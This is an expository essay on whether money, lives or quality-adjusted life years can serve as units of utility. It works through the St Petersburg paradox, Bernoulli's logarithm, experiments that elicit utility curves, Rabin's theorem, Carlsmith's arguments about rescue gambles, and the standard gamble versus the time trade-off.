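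A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays 1 ducat, on the second 2 ducats, on the third 4 ducats, and so on, doubling each time. The average payoff is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …,

which is infinite. A player who valued gambles by their average payoff would give everything they owned for a single game. But half of all games pay only 1 ducat, and hardly anyone would pay even 20 to play.

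The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem in 1713, with a die instead of a coin. According to Moscati, Bernoulli thought sensible people treat very improbable events as impossible, and so ignore the largest prizes. Gabriel Cramer, who simplified the game to coin tosses in 1728, thought mathematicians were mistaken to value the money by its quantity. He wrote that people of good sense value it by the use they can make of it.

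Cramer suggested two ways to do the same. We could treat all sums above 2²⁴ ducats, about 17 million, as equally good. The first 24 tosses then contribute half a ducat each and all the later ones together contribute 1, so the game is worth 13 ducats. Or we could suppose that the satisfaction from a prize is proportional to its square root. The average satisfaction is then about 1.71, and the game is worth 1.71², or about 2.9 ducats. Cramer pointed out that the price is the sum whose loss would matter as much as the average satisfaction, not the 1.71 itself.

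### Bernoulli's logarithm

The best-known answer came from Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli. His *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, published in Latin in 1738 and in English in 1954, begins with a very poor man whose lottery ticket gives him an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thought the man would be wise to sell the ticket for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. The average payoff is 10,000 ducats whoever holds the ticket, so it can't be what the ticket is worth to both of them.

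Bernoulli assumed that a small gain adds utility in proportion to its size, and in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. If x is wealth and b is a constant, then

dU = b dx/x, and therefore U(x) = b log(x/a),

where a is the person's present wealth. The constants a and b only set the zero and the unit. Wealth here includes the ability to earn. If a beggar who collects 10 ducats a year would not give up begging for less than 100 ducats, Bernoulli counted him as owning 100.

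Suppose a coin flip will leave someone with a total wealth of either $50,000 or $200,000. The average is $125,000, but the expected utility, with b = 1 and a = 1, is

½ log 50,000 + ½ log 200,000 = log √(50,000 × 200,000) = log 100,000.

On this curve, every doubling of wealth adds the same utility. Since $100,000 is one doubling above $50,000 and one below $200,000, the flip is worth exactly as much as having $100,000 for certain.

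Bernoulli used the rule to explain insurance. A merchant in St Petersburg is shipping goods from Amsterdam that he can sell for 10,000 rubles. Five ships in a hundred sink on this route, and insurance costs 800 rubles. The average loss is 500 rubles, so a merchant who wanted the most rubles on average would not insure. On the logarithmic curve, he should insure if he has less than 5,043 rubles apart from the cargo, and anyone with more than 14,243 rubles should be willing to insure him. Both gain expected utility from the deal, although on average the insurer gains as many rubles as the merchant loses.

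The same rule gives the coin game a modest value. It is worth 2 ducats to someone with nothing, about 3 to someone with 10 ducats, about 4 to someone with 100 and about 6 to someone with 1,000. A person would need a fortune of nearly 300 billion ducats for the game to be worth 20 ducats.

These figures depend on total wealth because Bernoulli applied his logarithm to everything the player would own after the game. *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation* (Schmeidler and Wakker, 1990), however, describes him as taking the logarithm of the prize alone, which would make the game worth the same amount to everyone. Cramer applied his square root to the prize. Economists were still arguing about whether to use wealth or the prize almost three centuries later.

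The logarithm grows slowly but has no upper limit, so larger prizes bring the problem back. If heads on toss n left the player with 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ ducats, the utilities would double at each toss and their average would be infinite again. The encyclopedia entry *St. Petersburg paradox* credits the mathematician Karl Menger with showing in 1934 that such a game exists for every unbounded utility function. Cramer's cap avoids this problem but has the drawbacks of any cap.

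Nicolaus Bernoulli accepted his cousin's rule for a man weighing his own prospects, but he thought the case was different for a judge who had to value several players' prospects fairly.

### Anchors, amounts and prices

Someone who measures utility in dollars may be using dollars only as anchors. Suppose a person with $100,000 and Bernoulli's logarithmic utility gives their present wealth a utility of 0, and one dollar more a utility of 1. Gaining $100,000 then has a utility of about 69,315, and losing $50,000 has a utility of about −69,315. These numbers describe the person's choices perfectly well, and nobody has assumed that 100,000 dollars are worth 100,000 times as much as one. We only have to state the starting wealth along with the dollar, because an extra dollar would add half as much utility if the person had $200,000. (We also have to state the circumstances, if the person values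 a dollar more in some than in others.)

A much stronger claim is that an outcome's utility is the number of dollars in it. This holds only for someone who is risk-neutral in dollars, and few people are when the sums are large. Arbital compares $1,000,000 for certain with an even chance of $2,000,010 or nothing. The gamble pays $5 more on average, but most people would take the million. If $0, $1,000,000 and $2,000,010 have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2, the gamble's expected utility is only 0.6, compared with 1 for the certain million. For small sums, as Bernoulli noted, counting the money is still roughly right.

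We can also use dollars to report certainty equivalents. These always rank one person's options correctly, because an option with higher expected utility has a larger certainty equivalent. These dollar figures are easy to mistake for utilities.

But we can't average certainty equivalents as we average utilities. The flip between $50,000 and $200,000 is worth $100,000. Suppose another coin decides whether the person faces that flip or ends up with $400,000. The two certainty equivalents average $250,000, but on the logarithmic curve the whole gamble is worth only √(100,000 × 400,000) = $200,000. The person would therefore rather have $225,000 for certain than take the gamble, yet anyone who averaged the certainty equivalents would advise them to take it.

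A gamble can also have two prices for the same person. Suppose someone with $100,000 and logarithmic utility owns a ticket with an even chance of paying $100,000 or nothing. They should sell it for anything above $41,421. If they didn't own the ticket, they should pay no more than $38,197 for it, because paying for it would leave them with less money if it lost. Bernoulli noticed this gap and added that it is tiny when the player's fortune is large. Asking what something is worth to a person in dollars is therefore incomplete unless we say whether they already own it.

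### Betting nickels on poker dice

Bernoulli derived his curve from an assumption about small gains. To find a real person's curve, we have to observe that person's choices. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes an early attempt to do this by the statistician Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology. They ran their experiment at Harvard from February to May 1949 and published it in 1951.

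The subjects were ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard. Each received a dollar to bet with at the start of every session. The experimenters showed a card with a poker hand made of dice, such as 66431, and a sum of money. A subject who accepted the bet rolled five dice, won the sum if the roll beat the hand, and otherwise lost five cents. The subjects knew the true odds for every hand.

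Mosteller and Nogee gave no change a utility of 0 and losing five cents a utility of −1. Suppose a subject has one chance in six of beating a hand and is indifferent to betting on it when the prize is M. Then

0 = 1/6 × U(M) + 5/6 × (−1), so U(M) = 5.

M would be 25 cents for a risk-neutral person, more for a risk-averse person and less for someone who liked risk. The experimenters repeated this with seven hands to find the sums of money that had utilities of 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 101 for each subject, then joined the points with straight lines.

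They varied the prize rather than the odds because most people understand money better than probabilities. They also had to define indifference, since the same person would accept a bet one day and refuse it the next. They borrowed an idea from the psychologist Louis Thurstone and called a subject indifferent to a bet if he accepted it half the time.

The method produced a curve for everyone except one student, whose bets were too erratic. The students tended to be risk-averse, while the guardsmen tended to like risk. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict how the subjects would respond to more complicated bets, with two hands to beat and two prizes. They judged these predictions "not so good as might be hoped", but right in their general direction.

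The Harvard Crimson reported Mosteller's opinion that a dollar meant more to the guardsmen than to the students. The curves can't show this, because the unit of each curve is how much losing a nickel matters to that subject, and the bets don't compare how much a nickel matters to different subjects.

Supporters of expected utility welcomed the experiment, and critics replied that the results were inconclusive or would not extend to realistic decisions. The psychologist Ward Edwards, another of Mosteller's doctoral students, objected that his own experiments suggested bettors don't take stated probabilities at face value. If a subject treats a chance of one in six as one in five, the prize M has a utility of 4 instead of 5. An experimenter who doesn't know what probability the subject is using has one equation with two unknowns, that probability and the utility of M.

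The philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel designed an experiment to avoid this problem and ran it with nineteen Stanford students in 1954. Davidson and Suppes also tried offering seven music students classical records as prizes instead of money. So many of the students' choices were circular that it was hard even to rank the records, probably because the students found them too similar. Experimenters who use money at least avoid this difficulty, since people can easily tell that a dollar is better than fifty cents.

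### When the questions change the answer

Later research supported Edwards's worry. McCord and de Neufville (1986) reported in *Lottery Equivalents* that the usual methods produce different utility curves depending on the probabilities in the questions.

Suppose, for example, that a woman's utility is linear in money, but she treats a 50% chance as if it were 42% and a 10% chance as if it were 19%. She finds a 50% chance of $1,000 as good as $420 for certain, so we conclude that $420 has half the utility of $1,000 and that she is risk-averse. She finds a 10% chance of $1,000 as good as $190 for certain, so we conclude that $190 has a tenth of the utility of $1,000 and that she likes risk. Both conclusions result from how she treats probabilities, so we learn nothing from them about what money is worth to her.

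McCord and de Neufville blamed the special attraction of certainty and proposed comparing lotteries only with other lotteries. Andreoni and Sprenger found some support for this in *Uncertainty Equivalents* (2010). Expected utility described choices well when every option was clearly uncertain, but failed near certainty for about 40% of their subjects.

The form of the question also matters. Suppose someone finds $400 as good as a 50% chance of $1,000. If we later ask what chance of $1,000 would be as good as $400, the answer should be 50%. In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) asked the same people linked questions like these in four experiments, and found serious inconsistencies in every experiment. Their preferred explanation is that people told about a sure $400 start to think of it as already theirs. The gamble then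 looks like a chance to win $600 or lose $400, so they demand better odds.

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) presents a way to measure utility that doesn't depend on how people treat probabilities. In this "trade-off method", the subject chooses between two investments whose returns, in thousands of German marks, depend on which of two candidates wins an election.

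| | Candidate 1 wins | Candidate 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Old investment | 80 | 100 |
| New investment | 10 | Y |

The subject names the value of Y that makes the investments equally good. Call it x₁. We then replace the 100 in the table with x₁ and ask for a new Y, which we call x₂. The new investment always gives up the same thing if Candidate 1 wins, namely the difference between 80 and 10. If the subject gives a weight of q to a victory by Candidate 2, the two answers imply that

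q(U(x₁) − U(100)) = (1 − q)(U(80) − U(10)) = q(U(x₂) − U(x₁)).

The weight q cancels, so U(x₂) − U(x₁) = U(x₁) − U(100). The steps from 100 to x₁ and from x₁ to x₂ add the same utility, and we don't need to know what the subject thinks of the candidates' chances. We can extend the series as far as we like by asking more questions of the same kind.

Wakker and Deneffe tried this with finance researchers in Mannheim and economics students in Maastricht, using imaginary payoffs, and analysed 36 people's answers. The researchers' average answers were 215, 345, 503 and 709 thousand marks. Starting from 100 thousand, the four equal steps in utility therefore took 115, 130, 158 and 206 thousand marks, each more than the last.

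The subjects also answered standard gambles. If we give 100 a utility of 0 and x₄ a utility of 1, the trade-off method gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The standard gambles gave average utilities of 0.36, 0.56 and 0.79, which makes people look more risk-averse. Questions about certainty equivalents gave results close to those of the trade-off method. An agent who satisfied von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms would give the same utilities under all three methods.

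The trade-off method needs more questions than the older methods, and an error in x₁ affects every later answer. McCord and de Neufville had criticised other methods for building on earlier answers in this way. But the experiments in *Equal Tails* support the trade-off method. When the researchers corrected two of the older methods for how people treat probabilities, the results agreed with the trade-off method's.

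### Rabin's theorem

Many people would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If utility depends on total wealth, a gentle curve like Bernoulli's logarithm can't explain their refusal. A person with logarithmic utility and wealth w accepts this bet whenever (w − 100)(w + 110) is greater than w², which is true for anyone with more than $1,100.

No other concave curve gives a believable explanation either. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that even slight risk aversion over modest sums implies absurd risk aversion over large ones. Someone with concave utility who would refuse the $100 bet at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

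To see why, let 1 util be the utility the person would lose by losing $100 now. Since they refuse the bet, gaining $110 adds at most 1 util. Concavity means that later dollars add no more than earlier ones, so the last $100 of that gain adds at most 10/11 of a util. Now imagine that the person is $110 richer. They still refuse the bet, so another $110 can't add more than they would lose by losing $100, which is at most 10/11. Repeating the argument multiplies the limit by 10/11 every time. However much the person gains, the total is never more than

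1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 utils.

Losses work the other way. Losing a second $100 costs at least 1 util, again by concavity. Now imagine that the person is $200 poorer. The dollars just above them are worth at least as much, on average, as the first $100 they lost, so gaining $110 would add at least 1.1 utils. They still refuse the bet, so losing a third $100 must cost at least 1.1 utils, and so must losing a fourth. The cost rises by at least another tenth after every $200. Losing $1,000 therefore costs at least

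2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641) = 12.2 utils,

which is more than any gain can make up for.

The theorem doesn't require the person to refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. Suppose they refuse it only until they are $10,000 richer than they are now. The same arithmetic shows that they would still refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $700,000.

### Is total wealth the mistake?

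Rabin took his theorem as strong evidence against expected utility theory. He attributed people's caution to loss aversion, the tendency to care more about losing a sum than about gaining it. On this account, utility depends on changes in a person's wealth rather than on the total.

Others thought that Rabin had refuted only the assumption about total wealth. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to outcomes of any kind, so an outcome can be "gaining $110" rather than "having $100,110". If outcomes are gains and losses, and gaining nothing has a utility of 0, refusing the bet implies only that U(+$110) + U(−$100) is at most 0. Refusing it when richer gives the same inequality, so Rabin's chain of steps never begins. The economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj defended such a view in 2006, and Ariel Rubinstein proposed that the term "expected utility" cover it. In *Resolving Rabin's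 Paradox* (2017), Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues consider much of the disagreement a matter of terminology.

Replacing wealth with gains solves only part of the problem, as an experiment that Cox and other colleagues published in 2013 shows. They offered 41 German students choices such as €3,000 for certain or an even chance of €2,900 or €3,110, and arranged with a casino to give the students a small chance of being paid. At six amounts from €3,000 to €110,000, a majority chose the certain sum. Every outcome is a gain, so we could repeat Rabin's argument with gains in place of wealth. The students' choices make sense if they treated each certain sum as already theirs and saw €2,900 as a loss of €100, but then the starting point for measuring gains and losses changes with each question.

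Bleichrodt and colleagues tested this on 77 students in Rotterdam. 88% of them refused a coin flip to win €11 or lose €10. The researchers then presented one decision in two ways, with the chances adjusted slightly for each student but close to even on average.

| | Payment first | Sure option | Gamble | Final amounts | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible loss | €11 | €0 | +€11 or −€10 | €11, or €22 or €1 | 78% |
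| Gains only | €1 | €10 | €21 or €0 | €11, or €22 or €1 | 62% |

The final amounts are identical, so anyone whose utility depends on total wealth should make the same choice both times. More students avoided the gamble when they could lose money. The researchers conclude that the changing starting point causes Rabin's paradox. Their evidence supports a real effect, but the difference is only 16 percentage points in a small sample, and most students preferred the sure option even when they couldn't lose any money.

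People may also refuse the $100 bet because they underweight the chance of winning. Someone with linear utility who gives the winning half of a coin flip a weight below 10/21, or about 48%, will refuse it without refusing absurdly good bets. Bleichrodt and colleagues tested this explanation too. They measured the chance that each student treated as a half, which averaged 63%, and offered the €11 bet again with that chance of winning. This should have removed any reluctance caused by underweighting, but 74% still refused. Giving up expected utility also doesn't necessarily avoid Rabin's argument, because Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that similar arguments apply to a wide range of alternatives.

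If loss aversion is the explanation, a dollar isn't a single unit even for one person at one level of wealth. Bleichrodt and colleagues estimate that losses count about twice as much as gains, so a unit defined by losing a dollar would be about twice as large as one defined by gaining a dollar. We could specify which we mean, and treat "€11 after refusing to risk a loss" and "€11 after choosing a sure gain" as different outcomes. By Broome's test, we may do so only if it is reasonable to prefer one to the other, and it is hard to see why it would be, since the student goes home with €11 either way.

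### Money as a measure of a standard of living

Economists also use dollars to measure how well off a consumer is when prices change. The money-metric utility of a bundle of goods is the least money that would buy, at fixed reference prices, something the consumer finds equally good. If the consumer prefers one bundle to another, it costs more to match the preferred one, so the dollar figures rank the bundles correctly, and we can find them without using gambles.

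Suppose a consumer cares only about meals and train trips. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that extra trips are useful only with the extra meals shown below, and vice versa. A meal costs $10. The last two columns give the money-metric utility of three monthly bundles when the reference price of a trip is $10 and when it is $50.

| | Meals | Trips | Trips at $10 | Trips at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
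| Basic | 100 | 10 | $1,100 | $1,500 |
| Comfortable | 150 | 20 | $1,700 | $2,500 |
| Well travelled | 160 | 60 | $2,200 | $4,600 |

Both columns rank the bundles in the same order, but the distances between bundles differ. At the lower fare, moving from basic to comfortable adds $600 and moving from comfortable to well travelled adds $500. At the higher fare, these steps add $1,000 and $2,100. The consumer's tastes and the bundles are the same in both columns, and only the reference price differs.

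This matters once we treat the dollar figures as utilities. Suppose the consumer can have the comfortable life for certain or toss a coin between the basic life and the well-travelled one. The coin toss averages $1,650 at the lower fare, less than the comfortable life's $1,700, but $3,050 at the higher fare, more than the comfortable life's $2,500. We would recommend opposite choices to the same person, depending on which year's fares we used.

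Using today's prices doesn't solve the problem, because prices will be different next year and the consumer's attitude to the coin toss need not change with them. If we give the basic life a utility of 0 and the well-travelled life a utility of 1, the comfortable life comes out at 0.55 with the lower fare and 0.32 with the higher fare. But the consumer might be indifferent between the comfortable life and a gamble with a 70% chance of the well-travelled life and a 30% chance of the basic one. The comfortable life would then have a utility of 0.7, which we could not have worked out from either column of prices.

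## Can lives or years of life be the unit?

Suppose a rescuer can either save ten people for certain or take a 1% chance of saving a thousand. If utility is the number of lives saved, the two options are equally good, because each saves ten people on average. Many people would still want to save the ten, since the gamble has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

This caution would be easy to explain if the prizes were dollars, because an extra dollar usually matters less to someone who already has plenty. But the thousandth person rescued has as much to lose as the first. Lives may therefore be a better unit of utility than dollars.

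### Ten people or a small chance of a thousand

In *On expected utility*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) starts from the premise that each life counts equally, so saving a thousand people is a thousand times better than saving one. In his main example, he favours a 1% chance of saving a thousand people over saving one for certain. If the certain option saved ten people instead, the same premise would make the two options equally good.

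One defence of the gamble is that someone who faced Carlsmith's choice many times, with a new draw each time, would almost certainly save about ten times as many people by gambling. Carlsmith finds this defence insufficient because a rescuer may face the choice only once. Repetition also doesn't help if the gambles all succeed or fail together, as they would if each depended on whether the same seven digits of pi were odd.

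*On expected utility, part 2* uses a series of coin flips to argue that a 1% chance of saving a thousand people is better than saving one for certain. Suppose a rescuer is always indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and an even chance of saving twice as many. Saving one person for certain is then as good as an even chance of saving two. Saving two for certain is as good as an even chance of saving four, so saving one for certain is also as good as a one-in-four chance of saving four. After seven flips, it is as good as a 1-in-128 chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving a thousand is better still, because it is more likely to succeed and would save more people.

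Replacing a prize with an equally good coin flip requires Independence. Carlsmith defends this step with the example of a rescuer who, before the first flip, prefers not to plan on a second, but who always wants a second if the first lands heads. This rescuer would pay a dollar to swap a two-flip ticket for a one-flip ticket, and after heads would pay another dollar to swap back.

The assumption about doubling is easier to reject. Suppose a cautious rescuer accepts an even chance only if it would save at least 2.6 times as many people. After seven flips, saving one person for certain is as good as a 1 in 128 chance of saving about 803. A 1% chance of saving a thousand is more likely to succeed and would save more people, so this rescuer should also prefer it to saving one person. But starting from ten people, five flips give a 1 in 32 chance of saving about 1,188, which is as good as saving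 ten for certain. That is clearly better than a 1% chance of saving a thousand, so the rescuer should save the ten.

Carlsmith also argues that a 1% chance of saving a thousand people is exactly as good as saving ten for certain. An urn holds a hundred numbered balls, and the rescuer will save a thousand people, including Bob, if ball 1 is drawn. Saving Bob on ball 2 instead seems to make no difference, because the two balls are equally likely. We can then move Sally to ball 3, John to ball 4, and so on, until ten people are assigned to each ball. The rescuer is now certain to save ten, and no step made things better or worse.

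For Bob, the move clearly makes no difference. For the rescuer, it changes expected utility by

1/100 × (U(1) − U(0)) − 1/100 × (U(1,000) − U(999)).

This is zero only if saving the first person adds as much utility as saving the thousandth. So the argument, by assuming that no such move makes a difference, assumes that utility is linear in lives, which a cautious rescuer denies. The argument is still persuasive, because it is hard to see why Bob's rescue should be worth less when 999 strangers survive with him.

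Someone might reply that saving nobody is especially bad. Suppose a rescuer's utility is the number of people saved, plus 5 if anyone is saved. Saving ten for certain then has a utility of 15, and the 1% chance of saving a thousand has an expected utility of 10.05. In the urn, each of the first 99 moves puts someone on an empty ball and so adds 0.05 to the expected utility, which accounts for the whole difference. These preferences satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

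Carlsmith also considers what the people in danger would want. A thousand people are drowning, and the rescuer can save one of them at random or take a 1% chance of saving them all. The gamble raises each person's chance of living from 0.1% to 1%, so all thousand would want the rescuer to take it. If the rescuer could instead save ten at random, each person would have a 1% chance either way.

This is awkward for the rescuer with the bonus, who would save even six people for certain (a utility of 11) rather than gamble. That choice cuts everyone's chance of living from 1% to 0.6%. Carlsmith suggests that people who choose this way may care more about being someone who saved a life than about helping.

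The drowning people no longer agree if they know which ten the certain option would save. Those ten want the certain rescue, and the other 990 want the gamble. Carlsmith doubts that this knowledge should matter. If it did, everyone in his example would have a reason to pay beforehand to stop the rescuer from learning who the ten are.

But a rescuer who cares about fairness may disagree, like the parent who tosses a coin for the car. Saving the ten people nearest the boat gives everyone else no chance, while drawing lots gives all thousand the same chance. If it is reasonable to care about this, "ten people saved" covers several outcomes with different utilities. The value of saving one person can also depend on whether others are saved. If the thousand are the last speakers of a language, saving ten of them for certain preserves the language, which would probably be lost if the rescuer took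 the gamble.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay felt drawn to the certain rescue for another reason. In a real emergency, it is hard to be sure that a chance is 1%, but someone who is 99.9% certain of saving a person must have very good evidence. When the reader imagined having more time to decide and knowing the probability, the gamble seemed clearly better.

The case for making utility linear in lives is therefore mostly moral. It is fairly strong for a rescuer who wants only to help strangers and knows the probabilities, but the axioms alone don't require linearity. Carlsmith himself says that expected utility theory requires consistency and leaves people to decide what each outcome is worth.

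### One epidemic, two descriptions

We could try to measure how much people value different numbers of lives by offering them gambles, but their answers depend on the wording. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 Americans and choose between two programmes for fighting it. They described the outcomes to one group as lives saved and to another as deaths.

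| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will | 72% of 152 people |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 will | 22% of 155 people |

Both groups had the same options, and anyone who only counts lives should be indifferent between them. But most people avoided the risk when they read about lives saved and took it when they read about deaths.

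Suppose we use these answers to build a utility scale, with 0 for 600 deaths and 1 for none. The gamble then has an expected utility of 1/3. The answers of most people in the first group imply that 400 deaths have a utility above 1/3, while those of most people in the second imply a utility below 1/3. The gap of 50 percentage points between the groups is far too large to come from chance differences between the people in them.

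Part of the difference may come from ambiguity. "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400, so some people may have taken it to mean "at least 200". If they took it to mean exactly 200, it is hard to defend both answers, because the same number of people live and die under either wording. Anyone building a scale from such questions should ask them in both forms and let people reconsider answers that conflict.

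### Years of life in full health

A count of lives also leaves out differences between them. Saving a life only postpones a death, perhaps by eighty years for a child and by two for someone aged ninety-five. Some of those years may be healthy and others full of pain.

Health economists count quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, to allow for both the length and the quality of life. They give each state of health a weight, usually called its utility, and multiply it by the number of years a person spends in that state. A weight of 0 represents being dead and a weight of 1 represents perfect health, according to the *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) from NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to use. One QALY is a year in perfect health, two years with a weight of 0.5, or any other combination whose product is 1.

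Two common ways to find the weight are the standard gamble and the time trade-off. We can apply both to a condition from Bleichrodt and Johannesson's *The Validity of QALYs* (1997). People with it often have moderate to severe pain, can't do some tasks at home or at work, can't take part in many leisure activities, and have some difficulty washing and dressing. Suppose Eva has this condition and expects to live another 25 years.

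In the standard gamble, we offer Eva a treatment that gives her 25 years in full health with probability p and otherwise kills her immediately. If she is indifferent between this treatment and her present condition when p is 0.8, the condition has a weight of 0.8.

In the time trade-off, we ask Eva how many years in full health would be as good as 25 years with the condition. If she says 16, the weight is 16/25 = 0.64.

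Eva's answers can be consistent with each other. If her utility for T years in full health is √T, then 16 healthy years have a utility of 4, and so do 25 years with the condition. Since 25 healthy years have a utility of 5, she needs a 4/5 chance of success to accept the treatment. Her attitude to risk affects her answer to the standard gamble but not to the time trade-off, which involves no risk.

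Neither weight predicts all of Eva's choices. Suppose an operation offers her a 70% chance of 25 healthy years and a 30% chance of death, or 0.7 × 25 = 17.5 QALYs on average. With a weight of 0.64, her present prospects are worth 16 QALYs, so we would recommend the operation, although she would refuse it. With a weight of 0.8, they are worth 20 QALYs, so we would correctly advise against it. But we would also advise her to refuse a drug that is certain to cure her and leave her 18 years to live, even though she would gladly take it.

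### When QALYs are a utility function

The two weights agree if Eva is risk-neutral in years of life. In *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status* (1980), Joseph Pliskin, Donald Shepard and Milton Weinstein worked out when the number of QALYs is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. They were interested in heart and kidney disease, where the best treatment may depend on how a patient weighs length of life against health. As Bleichrodt and Johannesson explain, the patient's preferences must satisfy three conditions in addition to the usual axioms:

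- Mutual utility independence: the patient's choices among gambles over length of life don't depend on their state of health, and their choices among gambles over health don't depend on how long they will live.
- Constant proportional trade-off: the share of their life that the patient would give up for full health doesn't depend on how long they have left. Eva would give up 9 of 25 years, so she must also give up 3.6 of 10 years.
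- Risk neutrality: the patient is risk-neutral in years of life, whatever their state of health.

If a patient satisfies the first two, their utility has the form (w × T)^r, where w is the weight from the time trade-off, T is the number of years and r depends on their attitude to risk. Eva satisfies both, with r = ½. Her utility would equal her number of QALYs only if r were 1.

Risk neutrality is nearly sufficient on its own. *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality* (Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson, 1997) replaces the other two conditions with the zero-condition, which requires only that all states of health are equally good if they last for no time.

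The proof is short. For each state of health Q, risk neutrality makes utility linear in the number of years, so

U(Q, T) = C(Q) + V(Q) × T.

If T is 0, the utility is C(Q), and by the zero-condition this must be the same number for every state. Subtracting it from all the utilities leaves

U(Q, T) = V(Q) × T.

If we choose the unit so that a year in full health has a utility of 1, then V(Q) is the QALY weight. Conversely, anyone whose utility is their number of QALYs must satisfy both conditions. Since hardly anyone would dispute the zero-condition, Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that QALYs are as defensible as risk neutrality in years of life.

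We can still add any constant to U without affecting a patient's choices, but not to the weights. Ten years with a weight of 0.5 provide 5 QALYs, fewer than the 6 from six years in full health. If we added 1 to every weight, the ten years would count as 15 and the six as 12, reversing the order. The weights have a natural zero because we multiply them by time. AQoL, a group that produces quality-of-life questionnaires, describes a related requirement that a 10% increase in the weight be as good as a 10% increase in the number of years.

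The theorem covers only people whose health stays the same until they die. To add up QALYs when health changes, analysts usually also assume that the value of each period doesn't depend on the person's health in other periods. A year of pain then counts the same whether it follows ten healthy years or ten years of pain.

### Do people meet the conditions?

Most people aren't risk-neutral in years of life. Bleichrodt and Johannesson report that studies of preferences over length of life typically reject risk neutrality. In the one exception, risk neutrality held for a hypothetical average respondent but for few actual respondents.

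One remedy is to count later years for less. If each year counts 5% less than the one before, twenty healthy years count as 12.8 years and forty count as 17.4. Someone who is risk-neutral in these discounted years would value a coin flip between forty healthy years and immediate death at only about 11 healthy years. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that their theorem still holds if T is the number of discounted years, which makes the theorem more realistic. But utility is then no longer proportional to the length of a healthy life.

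Bleichrodt and Johannesson tested other conditions on 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam. To test constant proportional trade-off, they asked each student about the same health state lasting 10 years and lasting 30. They also tested utility independence, under which the weight from a standard gamble doesn't depend on how long the health state lasts.

Only 39 students gave answers that exactly satisfied constant proportional trade-off, 23 satisfied utility independence, and 10 satisfied both. But the students weren't used to trading years of life, and many gave a range of answers they found it hard to choose between. After allowing for this imprecision, Bleichrodt and Johannesson estimated that up to 155 students satisfied constant proportional trade-off, up to 130 utility independence, and up to 118 both. They concluded that constant proportional trade-off holds approximately and that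 the evidence for utility independence is much weaker.

Other studies have found that people give up a larger share of their remaining life when they have longer left, and that some won't give up any when they have only a short time left. A weight from questions about ten years may therefore be wrong for patients with one year left. Ten years appears to be the most common period in time trade-off studies, according to *The time horizon matters* (2015).

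### Which number is the utility?

Standard gambles typically give higher weights than time trade-offs, as they do for Eva. A rating scale, on which people mark how good a state is, often gives lower weights. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma* (2002), patients rated seven possible states of health and their own current health, and in every case the ratings were lower than the weights from standard gambles.

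*EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) reports on about 7,000 adults surveyed in 2017. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their own health at 79.2 on average. They also filled in a questionnaire that researchers score using time trade-offs by members of the public, and their average score was 0.891. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because other people's preferences determine the second, and zero on the rating scale means the worst health imaginable rather than death.

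Some researchers consider the standard gamble the gold standard because it comes directly from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, but according to AQoL, people don't satisfy the theory's axioms. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* (2013) reports that people also have difficulty with probabilities, and that George Torrance and his colleagues developed the time trade-off as a simpler alternative.

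The dispute is hard to settle because Eva's answers, 0.8 and 0.64, fit two explanations. She may treat probabilities correctly and have a utility of √T for T healthy years. Then 0.8 is her utility on a scale from immediate death to 25 healthy years, and 0.64 is only a ratio of years. Or she may be risk-neutral in healthy years and treat an 80% chance as if it were 64%. Then 0.64 is the utility, and 0.8 results from her mistake about probabilities. We can't tell which explanation is right by asking her the same two questions again.

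The time trade-off has its own biases. People who care less about the distant future are more willing to give up their last years, which lowers the weight, while reluctance to give up any life raises it. These biases may partly cancel out.

In *What is it going to be, TTO or SG?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2020) had 119 students value states of health by both the time trade-off and the standard gamble, then asked which results better reflected their views. The students generally favoured the time trade-off, especially for severe states, and when they could change their answers, they lowered them on average. This supports the time trade-off as a description of how people value health. But "utility" in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense has to predict choices among gambles, and a time trade-off can do this only with an added assumption about risk.

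### Worse than death

Some people would rather die immediately than spend years in the worst states of health. We can measure how bad they consider such a state by comparing immediate death with a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise leaves them in the bad state for the same length of time. If someone is indifferent when p is 0.4, then

0 = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × V, so V = −0.67.

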